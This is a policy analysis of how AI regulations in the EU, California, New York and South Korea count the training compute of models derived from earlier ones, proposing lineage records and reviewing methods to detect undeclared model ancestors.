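The final rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this deadline may apply to a release today if it descends from such a model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 in 2026. If K2.5 is legally a version of K2, the later deadline may cover both. But the Commission defines a large pretraining run as a foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities, and K2.5's run, nearly as long as K2's, could meet that definition by itself.

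### The one-third rule

The European Commission thinks a company that modifies another company's model should become a provider with duties of its own only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The test is relative because compute rises with both model size and the amount of data. A fixed FLOP threshold would cover a company that trains a large model on a little new text but not one that trains a small model on a lot. If an outside company had made DeepSeek's V3.1 extension, it would have used about 6 per cent of V3's pretraining compute, so it would not have become a provider.

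A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification and the new training data. The European Commission says this lets most developers build on existing models without a heavy burden, and it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, by the law firm Orrick (2025), notes that neither the act nor the guidelines specify who must update the model's documentation after a modification below the one-third threshold. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original provider, even though that provider made no change.

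If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a third of the threshold for that model's class. If the original has systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Both substitutes are the lowest values for their class of model, so a modifier almost never benefits from not knowing the original model's compute. Suppose the original took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who knows this may use up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while one who doesn't may use only a fortieth of that. The substitute could be higher than a third of the real figure if the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk even though its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

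Errors in the original model's declared compute carry over into the test. A company that adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model with a declared 4 × 10²⁴ has added 30 per cent. If the true figure for the original was 30 per cent below the declared one, an error the guidelines tolerate, the real share is 43 per cent.

The one-third test works poorly for merged models. A company that averages other companies' models uses almost no compute, so it would never pass the threshold, and it isn't clear which of those models counts as the original. The Commission could still find that a merge changed the model significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

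The guidelines also have no rule for an ancestor shared by the parent models, such as DeepSeek-V3 in TNG's R1T2. Counting V3 once is the better reading, because the provider has to include the compute that trained the weights, and DeepSeek used that compute only once.

### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 is well over the one-third limit. K2 and K2.5 together took 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so if both count as the original model, the limit is about 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the lower estimate of Cursor's own training, 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is more than four times that. Cursor would therefore count as the provider of Composer 2 if it offered the product in the EU.

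The total training compute across Composer 2's lineage exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP on both the lower and the higher estimate. Cursor's own part exceeds that threshold only on the higher estimate, so on the lower one Composer 2 is presumed to have systemic risk only because the EU counts Moonshot's training too. Moonshot's own total for K2.5 is below 10²⁵ FLOP, at least before reinforcement learning.

The rule on synthetic data may raise the EU total further, because the model's attempts during reinforcement learning are not public and Cursor's percentages may leave out the compute used to generate them.

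The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would meet the one-third criterion, which it called primarily forward-looking. Cursor launched Composer 2 eight months later.

### Four companies, 30 per cent each

The test becomes harder to apply when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose the first provider trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and four other companies then modify it one after another, each adding 30 per cent to its total compute.

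| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | Total afterwards (FLOP) | Share of the model it received | Share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 39% |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 51% |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 66% |

The last model has 1.3⁴, or 2.86, times the compute of the first and is over the 10²⁵ threshold. Whether any of the four companies becomes a provider depends on the meaning of "original model", which the guidelines don't define.

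If it means the model each company received, none of them does, because every step is under a third. Nobody then has to notify the Commission, even though the final model has crossed the threshold. Nine such steps would multiply the compute more than tenfold, and still nobody would have to notify the Commission. If Orrick's inference is right, the first provider would remain responsible for the final model, which it may never have seen.

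If "original model" means the first model, company 2 becomes a provider because it added 39 per cent. If company 2's model then counts as a new original, company 3 is under the limit again with 30 per cent, and company 4 is over it with 39 per cent. Otherwise, companies 3 and 4 are both over. Company 4 is a provider either way and has to notify the Commission.

The Commission's reasons favour comparing with the first model. For systemic-risk models, it justifies the test by arguing that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. In this chain, company 1's provider assessed only the first model. The wording also refers to the "original provider", and company 1 hasn't become a provider. However, a company normally knows the model it received better than one several steps back. If company 4 could neither learn nor estimate the first model's compute,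 the fallback would apply, and its 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 80 times the limit.

A short chain can produce the same problem. A company that adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ uses 31 per cent of the original's compute, and the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. The draft covered this case. A modifier would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original was below 10²⁵, the modifier knew or should have known the original's compute, and the sum of the two was above the threshold. The European Commission's reason was that nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk, so the modified model would reach the market unassessed. The final section on modifiers omits that provision. Under the annex, all the compute still counts towards the total, but the total has no legal effect because there is no provider to calculate it.

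### The 2026 amendments to the AI Act

The EU amended the act in 2026, and the act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules for high-risk systems and bans apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no changes that affect the compute thresholds or how compute from earlier models is counted. The firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's page dates them to July 2025, and the firm reports the 2025 figure of 10²³.

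The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament, and it has promised to revise the guidelines as technology and practice change. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A dispute over a chain like the one above could now end in court, where judges would have to decide what "original model" means.

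### California

California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the threshold, so whether the law applies depends on the count.

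If one company does all the training, the compute from all its runs is added together. The wording is less clear when another company trained the preceding model. On a narrow reading, the law counts only the developer's own training, not the other company's base run. On a wider reading, "the developer applies" describes only the modifications, so the original training run counts no matter who carried it out. The wider reading fits the sentence better. The modifications are "subsequent" to the original run and apply to a "preceding" model, so the original run is most naturally that model's own training.

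But the duties fall on a frontier developer, which the law defines as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations to do it. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 4 × 10²⁵. On the wider reading, the result is a frontier model, with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Neither company used more than 10²⁶ itself, so probably neither is a frontier developer and neither has duties for the model.

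A lawyer could argue that the compute counted toward the threshold includes the original run, so a developer who continues training the model inherits the whole total, but the words "the person has used" make that hard to defend. The ambiguity doesn't affect Cursor's existing models, because even the lineage sum of Composer 2.5, 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well below the threshold. It also doesn't affect the larger model that Cursor announced it was training from scratch with SpaceXAI, which at more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the threshold under any counting method.

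SB 53 has no specific rule for upcycling, merging or distillation. Upcycling a model and training it further would presumably be a material modification. Merging might be one too, but it would add almost nothing to the developer's own compute, and the law has no rule for counting an ancestor that several parent models share. For distillation, the definition doesn't mention the teacher model's training compute.

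### New York

New York's RAISE Act once had an explicit rule for distillation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Under that clause, a student model's status depended on its teacher, regardless of the student's own operation count. This rule would have closed the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. Because the clause didn't add the teacher's compute to the student's, nobody had to decide what fraction of it to count.

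The amendments of March 2026 removed the clause and brought the definitions in New York's act close to California's. A student model now qualifies only on the basis of its own training. As in California, there is also a question about how to treat the base model's training run when another company did it. The act takes effect in January 2027.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems based on the cumulative compute used to train them. Its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

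The word "cumulative" in the Korean act suggests that a company's own successive training runs add up. The act doesn't specify whether to count the compute of an ancestor from another company, or that of merged parents or teachers. The EU also started with the word "cumulative" and had no rule on inherited weights until the Commission set one in an annex. A Korean company that continued pretraining a foreign open model could defend declaring either the compute of its last run or the total for the model's lineage.

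### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's convention is simpler because Epoch AI doesn't have to decide who is responsible for a model. It includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the finished model's total and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. If Epoch AI treats everything after the base as fine-tuning, the total is the lineage sum and the fine-tuning figure is the last-run compute.

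For Composer 2.5, the estimates above would give a total of 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a separate entry of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the four-company chain, the total for the last model would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP no matter which companies did the training.

The convention works less well when the later training is a large pretraining run, as with K2.5. A researcher who enters K2.5 as a new model and overlooks its base would record half the lineage sum. Filling in the separate column also depends on what developers publish, and Cursor has published only percentages.

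### Five cases compared

"No rule" in the table means that the text has no provision for the case, so a developer could defend more than one figure.

| Text | Continued pretraining by the same firm | Continued pretraining by another firm | Upcycling | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Ancestor counts in full; legally the same model | Ancestor counts in full, but the modifier is a provider only above a third of the original's compute | Ancestor counts in full, as inherited weights | Parents count in full; no rule on shared ancestors | Teacher's training excluded; generating non-public data counts |
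| California, SB 53 | All runs count | Unclear for the model; the developer's duties depend on its own compute | Probably a material modification | No rule, including on shared ancestors | No rule |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | No rule, including on shared ancestors | No rule since the amendment |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "Cumulative" suggests that all runs count | No rule | No rule | No rule, including on shared ancestors | No rule |
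| Epoch AI | Base in the total, fine-tuning in a separate column | Same | Same, if the dense model counts as the base | No rule on shared ancestors | Outside the base-model convention |

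## What a lineage record must contain

To apply the European Union's one-third test or add up the compute behind a merged model, a company needs figures that only earlier developers have. A lineage record would provide those figures. It lists a model's ancestors, the steps between them and the compute used in each step, with one entry for every training run or merge. The three counts determine which fields an entry needs.

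### Seven fields

Each entry should identify its starting weights by their hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, so a company could publish hashes while keeping its weights private. Each entry should also give the hash of the weights produced, so that later entries can refer to them.

| Field | Count that fails without it | Reason |
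|---|---|---|
| Hash of every parent's weights | Lineage sum | A reader can't tell whether two parents share an ancestor, which should count only once |
| Kind of step (continued, upcycled, grown, pruned, merged, distilled) | From-scratch equivalent, lineage sum | The credited share differs between kinds of step, and a teacher's compute belongs on a separate line |
| Tokens and FLOP of the run | All three | There is nothing to add up, and the scaling laws for two-stage training need token counts |
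| Active and total parameters | From-scratch equivalent | The comparison model has to have the same size and design |
| Merge coefficients | From-scratch equivalent of a merge | A parent that supplied 2 per cent of the mixture looks the same as one that supplied half |
| Data overlap with the parent | From-scratch equivalent | The ancestor's compute counts for much less when the subject changes |
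| Who ran the step | Last-run compute | A reader can't tell where the final developer's own training began |

The fields marked for the from-scratch equivalent are for readers who can't measure the model's loss. These readers have to estimate the equivalent as C_new + r × C_ancestor, choosing r, the share of the ancestor's compute to credit, from the closest published experiment.

Each entry should list both tokens and FLOP, because the formula 6PD, which converts one into the other, fails for reinforcement learning. Where the formula does apply, a reader can use it to check the declared FLOP against the tokens and active parameters. In a distillation entry, the token count should also cover text that the teacher generated or scored, including discarded samples.

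Data overlap is the hardest field to define. A workable definition is the share of the new training text that comes from the same mixture as the parent's. If the overlap is 100 per cent and the model size is the same, r should be close to 1. For lower overlaps, there are only a few scattered experimental results, such as Liew and Kato's runs with 25 per cent replay. Developers who build on another company's model often don't know what it was trained on and would have to write "unknown".

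A lineage record needs hashes because model names can be ambiguous. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used AI agents to trace the ancestry of four openly documented models, including Ai2's Olmo 3. Identifying the ancestors was harder than extracting the information. A paper might give only a family name such as "Olmo 3 32B" while the code pointed to a particular checkpoint, and working out which of two dated releases a document referred to could take a lot of outside context. A hash would also settle which Kimi K2 checkpoint Kimi K2.5 started from, which Moonshot and NVIDIA describe differently.

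The same study suggests that the part of the record needed for the lineage sum would be short. Of the 1,654 links that Adhikesaven and colleagues verified, only 28 passed on weights. For Olmo 3, 4 of 481 links did. Most of the rest were to datasets, benchmarks and models that had generated or filtered training text. Fully recording the teachers would take much more work.

### A record with five entries

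In this invented lineage, a company called Ash trains a mixture-of-experts model from scratch. Birch and Cedar each continue its pretraining on a different subject. Dogwood merges their two models and trains the result on medical text. The hashes are shortened to four characters.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights produced | 3f9a | b27c | 81de | c604 | 5ea1 |
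| Parents' weights | none | 3f9a | 3f9a | b27c, 81de | c604 |
| Kind of step | From scratch | Continued (code) | Continued (mathematics) | Merged | Continued (medicine) |
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 500 billion | 300 billion | none | 200 billion |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Total parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
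| Merge coefficients | – | – | – | 0.6, 0.4 | – |
| Data overlap with parent | – | 25% | 10% | – | 10% |
| Run by | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Dogwood |
| FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 9.6 × 10²¹ |

Dogwood ran entries 4 and 5, so the last-run compute is 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The merge adds a negligible 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, three for each of the 100 billion parameters. If Dogwood had also run entry 2, its own training would come to 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, three and a half times as much, for the same model.

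To get the lineage sum, a reader starts at entry 5 and follows the parents' hashes back. Entry 5 leads to the merge, the merge leads to entries 2 and 3, and both of those lead to 3f9a. Because the two hashes match, the reader counts Ash's run once:

4.8 × 10²³ + 2.4 × 10²² + 1.4 × 10²² + 3.0 × 10¹¹ + 9.6 × 10²¹ = 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP

If the record contained only names, and Birch and Cedar had used different names for Ash's model, a reader could mistake it for two models and arrive at 1.0 × 10²⁴.

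The from-scratch equivalent remains uncertain. If r is between 0 and 1, the equivalent lies between the last-run compute and the lineage sum, which differ here by a factor of 55. An analyst can tell from the record to look for experiments on continued pretraining with little data overlap and a second stage much shorter than the first. If such experiments suggested an r of 10 per cent on medical text, the estimate would be 6.1 × 10²² FLOP.

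### Hugging Face metadata

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, already keeps a partial lineage record. Every model can have a model card, a text file that begins with structured metadata. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a developer can name a base model in the metadata, or several if the model is a merge. The site uses this field to link each model to its parents and to the models derived from it, and displays the links as a model tree.

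The field gives each parent's address on the site but no hash. The site sorts steps into four kinds: fine-tune, adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model), quantized copy (the same weights stored with less precision) and merge. Continued pretraining would have to go under "fine-tune", and so, presumably, would upcycling, growth and pruning. A step that added 30 billion tokens would have the same label as one that added 15 trillion. The documentation describes no field for tokens, FLOP or merge coefficients.

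Some developers publish merge coefficients in the configuration file of their merging software. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovered the coefficients of one merge to within 0.011 of the published values, using only samples of the weights. The coefficients are probably the easiest of the seven fields to fill in afterwards.

### Bills of materials

Software companies have a more formal tool, the software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models too.

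CycloneDX comes closer to a lineage record. In its current version, which became an international standard as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), a component can have a pedigree that lists its ancestors. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a speech model whose entry includes its parent's name and version, with links to the parent's own bill of materials. A program could follow those links from model to model back to the first one. Each ancestor is a component, so it can also have a hash, though the example doesn't include one. CycloneDX's *AI/ML* taxonomy reserves standard names for the parameter count and for tuning methods such as supervised fine-tuning.

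SPDX can also link a model to its ancestors and store hashes, but it leaves most of the training history to free text. Its *informationAboutTraining* field is a plain string in which a developer might mention fine-tuning. Its *hyperparameter* field holds pairs of names and values, intended for settings such as the learning rate. A developer could enter "training tokens: 500 billion" there, but software couldn't reliably find the entry unless developers agreed on the name. SPDX has fields for energy consumption, in units such as kilowatt-hours, but none for FLOP.

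| Field | Hugging Face metadata | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's hash | No, address only | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of step | Four kinds | Tuning methods; otherwise text | Text |
| Tokens and FLOP | No | Custom entry | Custom entry |
| Active and total parameters | Total, from the weight files | Parameter count; active as a custom entry | Custom entry |
| Merge coefficients | No | Custom entry | Custom entry |
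| Data overlap | Dataset names only | Dataset list only | Text |
| Who ran the step | Account that published the model | Publisher | Supplier |

The maintainers of each format would have to agree on names for perhaps four custom entries (tokens, FLOP, active parameters and merge coefficients) and on a longer list of steps, but they would not need to redesign the format.

Filling in the fields is the bigger obstacle. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated CycloneDX files for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average file scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Only 39 per cent listed a dataset, and 25 per cent listed any hyperparameters. Nineteen files had an entry for energy consumption, and none had anything in the field for training information,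 although the generating tool may have missed some information in the model cards. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 were meaningful. The score didn't test whether a file named a parent model, so a file could get full marks without recording any lineage.

### Signing the weights

A hash can show that two files are identical, but a digital signature is needed to show who made them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which a developer lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files came from that developer and that nobody has altered them since. NVIDIA already signs its model versions this way.

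The signature covers the finished model but does not record how the developer trained it. The format has an optional section for extra information, though, and Maruseac and colleagues mention plans to include training data sources and the hardware used. If a developer put the parents' hashes and the FLOP there, the signature would cover the lineage entry as well as the weights. Birch could not later deny having declared Ash's model as the parent of its own. It could still have signed a false entry, and detecting that requires testing the weights.

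Saving the same weights in another format or at lower precision changes the file hash, so a model built from a converted copy would seem to have an unknown parent. The record needs an entry for the conversion, with zero training compute, to link the copy to the original.

### How complete parent information is today

Horwitz and colleagues found in 2025 that fewer than 30 per cent of the more than 1.5 million models on Hugging Face named a parent. Information for the data-overlap field is about as scarce, even for models with at least one "like". Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started with the 148,729 such models in a snapshot of 8 August 2025 and added about 3,500 ancestors by following the base-model fields back. They could link only 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 models, about a quarter, to a training dataset, even counting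 datasets that only an ancestor had listed.

A base-model field can be empty without any information being missing, because the model started from random weights or because the uploader named the parent only in the card's text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of how many cards name the parent in their text. In its test on 2,055 links between derived models and their base models, a simple program that searched the card's text for model names, with the metadata removed, found the right base model in 54.3 per cent of cases.

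A lineage record needs much more than the parent model's name, including the kind of step that produced the new model from it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half had no label for this step. They trained a classifier to predict the missing labels from configuration files and tags, which raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The additional chains are reliable only if those predictions are accurate.

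Large developers leave gaps as well. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) traced by hand the models, datasets and other sources behind 15 model families, up to nine steps back. In 14 of the families, some links led to a source the developer had not named. Even Olmo 3, which its developers describe as fully open, had six sources whose documentation was missing or had disappeared.

Epoch AI, which specialises in compute figures, lists training compute for 38 per cent of the 3,731 models in its database, a base model for 19 per cent and fine-tuning compute for 7 per cent. Its training compute figures include the base model's training but its training times don't, so dividing one by the other for a fine-tuned model overestimates how fast its developer's chips ran.

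### Parents with unknown compute

Suppose Ash's token count was never published. It is better to enter a range for its compute and state the method behind it than to leave the field blank, which would omit the largest run from Dogwood's lineage sum. If an outside estimate of Ash's run is accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, the run took between 1.6 × 10²³ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lineage sum is between 2.1 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁴. That whole range is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, so a more precise figure isn't needed for that purpose. The legal fallback figures for unknown compute shouldn't go in this field, because they are limits on the modifier's own training, not estimates of the parent's.

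If the parent's weights are public, an analyst can also estimate its equivalent pretraining compute using Zhou and colleagues' method. That estimate belongs in a separate field because it can be a tiny fraction of the compute the parent's developer used.

### Parents withdrawn or renamed

Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 source models on Hugging Face, of which 1,612 (nearly 5 per cent) had been deleted. Deleting one of them, an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, broke 3,038 references. If the record includes a deleted model's hash, anyone who kept a copy can match it to the record, even if someone has since uploaded the model under another name.

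A link to a parent's record can break, so each developer should copy its parents' compute entries, with their signatures, into its own record. Dogwood's record would then contain all five entries, and a reader could still compute the lineage sum if Ash, Birch and Cedar took their pages down.

### Errors along a chain

If the compute figure for every run is within 30 per cent of the truth, the margin that the European Commission accepts, the lineage sum is too. Ash's run is 91 per cent of the total, so a 30 per cent error there shifts the sum by 27 per cent, while the same error in Dogwood's last run shifts it by about half a per cent. Checking Ash's entry, the first in the record, is therefore worth more than checking all the others.

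Errors multiply if developers pass on running totals instead of separate figures. If Ash's total is 30 per cent too high, and Birch's and Dogwood's developers each add their own compute to the total they inherit and overstate the sum by 30 per cent, the final figure is up to 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the true one. Ratios such as Cursor's "about a quarter" cause the same problem when each developer gives its compute only relative to the previous model. Every entry should therefore state the FLOP of its own run.

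The from-scratch equivalent is more prone to error. Most experiments measure the credited share over one step, so an analyst with a longer chain has to multiply the shares together. If each share could be off by a factor of two, the credit for an ancestor three steps back could be off by a factor of eight.

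## Detecting an ancestor that was not declared

A lineage record is useful only if its entries are true. Suppose a state declares that it trained a model from random weights with 10²⁴ FLOP, but it actually started from a checkpoint that had already taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and kept training on the same kind of data. The lineage sum is ten times the declared figure. With the exponent of 0.15 used earlier, the model's reducible loss would be about 29 per cent lower than the declaration implies, so judging the model by its declared compute would badly underestimate it.

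Better data or a better design can also lower a model's loss, so a surprisingly good model doesn't prove that its developer hid an ancestor. Inspectors also can't rely on the kind of carelessness that exposed Composer 2, when users spotted leftover references to Kimi. They need reliable training records, or a test that finds traces of the ancestor in the finished model.

### Training transcripts

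*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system that governments could use to check each other's large training runs. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip would save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory and log a hash of the copy. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and collect the hashes. For each hash, the chip's owner would have to produce a training transcript that accounts for the weights. The transcript contains the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and the saved checkpoints.

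Inspectors can detect an undeclared training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a month-long run. The run uses about 3,900 chips. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will have saved at least one copy by the end of the month. A chip picked at random then has a 3.7 per cent chance of holding a saved copy from the run, and inspecting 62 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover runs of this size worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

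Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original. Inspectors would instead pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one, train on the data listed between them, and compare the result with the later one. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so they would accept a small error relative to the distance the weights moved:

‖W′ − W₂‖ / average(‖W′ − W₁‖, ‖W₂ − W₁‖) < ε

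W₁ and W₂ are the reported checkpoints, W′ is the inspectors' result, and ε is the tolerance. To protect trade secrets, the developer would hand over only hashes at first, and the re-runs would happen on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

A developer could still invent a transcript afterwards. To make this harder, Shavit suggests that the chips log a hash of the settings and training data at the start of the run. At that point, nobody knows what weights a chip will later save, so the developer can't prepare a false history that ends in those weights.

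### Checking that a run started from random weights

To hide an ancestor model, a developer has to lie about where the training run began. Shavit describes two simple ways to do this. The developer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" where the last ended, or claim that the trained weights were the random starting point.

The proposed remedy would require every run to take its starting weights from a known pseudorandom generator, which expands a short number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The developer declares the seed, and the inspectors run the generator and compare its output with the starting weights. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion starting points, so a trained checkpoint has a negligible chance of being one of them. The check would also catch a partial transfer like Upstage's, because the 2.3 per cent of parameters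 copied from the older model would not match the generator's output.

Testing whether the starting weights look random is not enough. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how researchers broke proof of learning, an earlier scheme that relied on such tests. An attacker could choose a starting point that passed the tests but was close to the target weights, or construct training data that pushed the weights towards the target.

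Choi and colleagues block both attacks by deriving the seed from the training data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), s)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training documents, and s is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes both completely, so the developer can't tailor the data to starting weights it has already chosen. Inspectors can recompute the seed from the documents' hashes without reading the documents.

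The developer's remaining option is to start training honestly and switch to the hidden model later. Choi and colleagues detect this using the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than other text, an advantage that fades over time. For any document, they subtract the model's loss on it from the average loss on held-out text. The difference should be largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that document.

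Researchers trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and then forged training transcripts. In one forgery they joined the first nine checkpoints of one run to the later checkpoints of another, which is how a developer might hide an ancestor. The weights moved abnormally far at the join, and the checkpoints after it showed no memorisation of the data from before it. In another, they filled the gap with blends of the two models to avoid the jump, but the blends had not memorised the data that the transcript listed for them. When they secretly added extra training data to a single segment, the memorisation test did not detect it, but the weights still moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running it revealed the addition.

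The memorisation tests use 1 per cent of the training data and take about 1.3 per cent of the compute of the original run, not counting re-runs. Choi and colleagues call them an opening proposal and do not prove any guarantee. A developer might, for example, hide a jump by briefly using a lower learning rate than it reported. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 runs took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, less than a millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP, although they found that the memorisation signal was stronger in larger models.

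Reinforcement learning is a larger gap. A developer can't commit to the data in advance because the model generates it during training, and neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues solve this problem. In Composer 2.5, for example, additional training and reinforcement learning took 85 per cent of the compute. The random-start check could cover the earlier Kimi K2 pretraining, but inspectors would have weaker evidence about much of what followed.

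An honest developer who builds on an earlier model can't show that training started from random weights. The developer's transcript can instead begin with the hash of the parent's final checkpoint. The parent's transcript must then document where that checkpoint came from, and so on back to a random start. Choi and colleagues already allow for a developer who trains on one dataset after another, with a new seed for each. Upcycling and merging are easy to add, because inspectors can repeat the copying or averaging exactly in a few operations per weight.

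### Comparing the weights of two models

Without a transcript, an inspector can compare the finished model with possible ancestors. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so matching neurons in two unrelated models should rarely be in the same position. A descendant's neurons, however, usually stay in the positions they had in its ancestor.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a statistical test of whether two models had independent random starts. They pair each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, then measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. The p-value is the probability that two models with independent random starts would line up at least this well. The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, with p-values too small for a computer's standard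 number format. One descendant, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights, to see whether similar training could cause a false positive. It did not. The smallest of the 16 p-values, from four tests at four checkpoints, was 0.027, and about one in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

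Anyone can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons, which doesn't change what the model computes. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that first aligns the two models using their responses to the same text. It also works when the architectures differ, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when pruning the model into smaller ones. It still detected the relationship when they tried to defeat it by retraining individual feed-forward blocks from scratch. The second version's p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but over 141 unrelated pairs they behaved as p-values should.

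Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. They compute the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's, then measure how close it is to a simple reordering. The score, c, can be as high as n, the number of values in each embedding. For unrelated models, roughly,

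log p = log(n!) − c² / 2

The first term corrects for having searched all n! possible orderings. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where n is 896, had its embeddings erased and was retrained with a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Here log(n!) is about 5,200, so c has to exceed 102 before the result means anything. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, and the test detected nothing. After 12 billion it was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰. A developer who replaced the tokenizer to disguise a copied model would therefore have to keep further training very short, which would limit how good the model could be.

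The test also identified two upcycled Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 as descendants of their known ancestors. It found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which uses much of DeepSeek's design but not its weights. Adding random noise as large as the embeddings barely changed the score, although it cut Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 50 to 27 per cent, close to what guessing would score.

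Zhang and Goldstein used the public benchmark LeaFBench to measure how many related pairs of models each method finds when it may wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. Their method found all the related pairs, and the rival methods found 99, 94, 63 and 37 per cent. At that error rate, an inspector who compares one suspect model with a hundred public models should expect about one false match, so the small p-values matter as much as the high detection rates.

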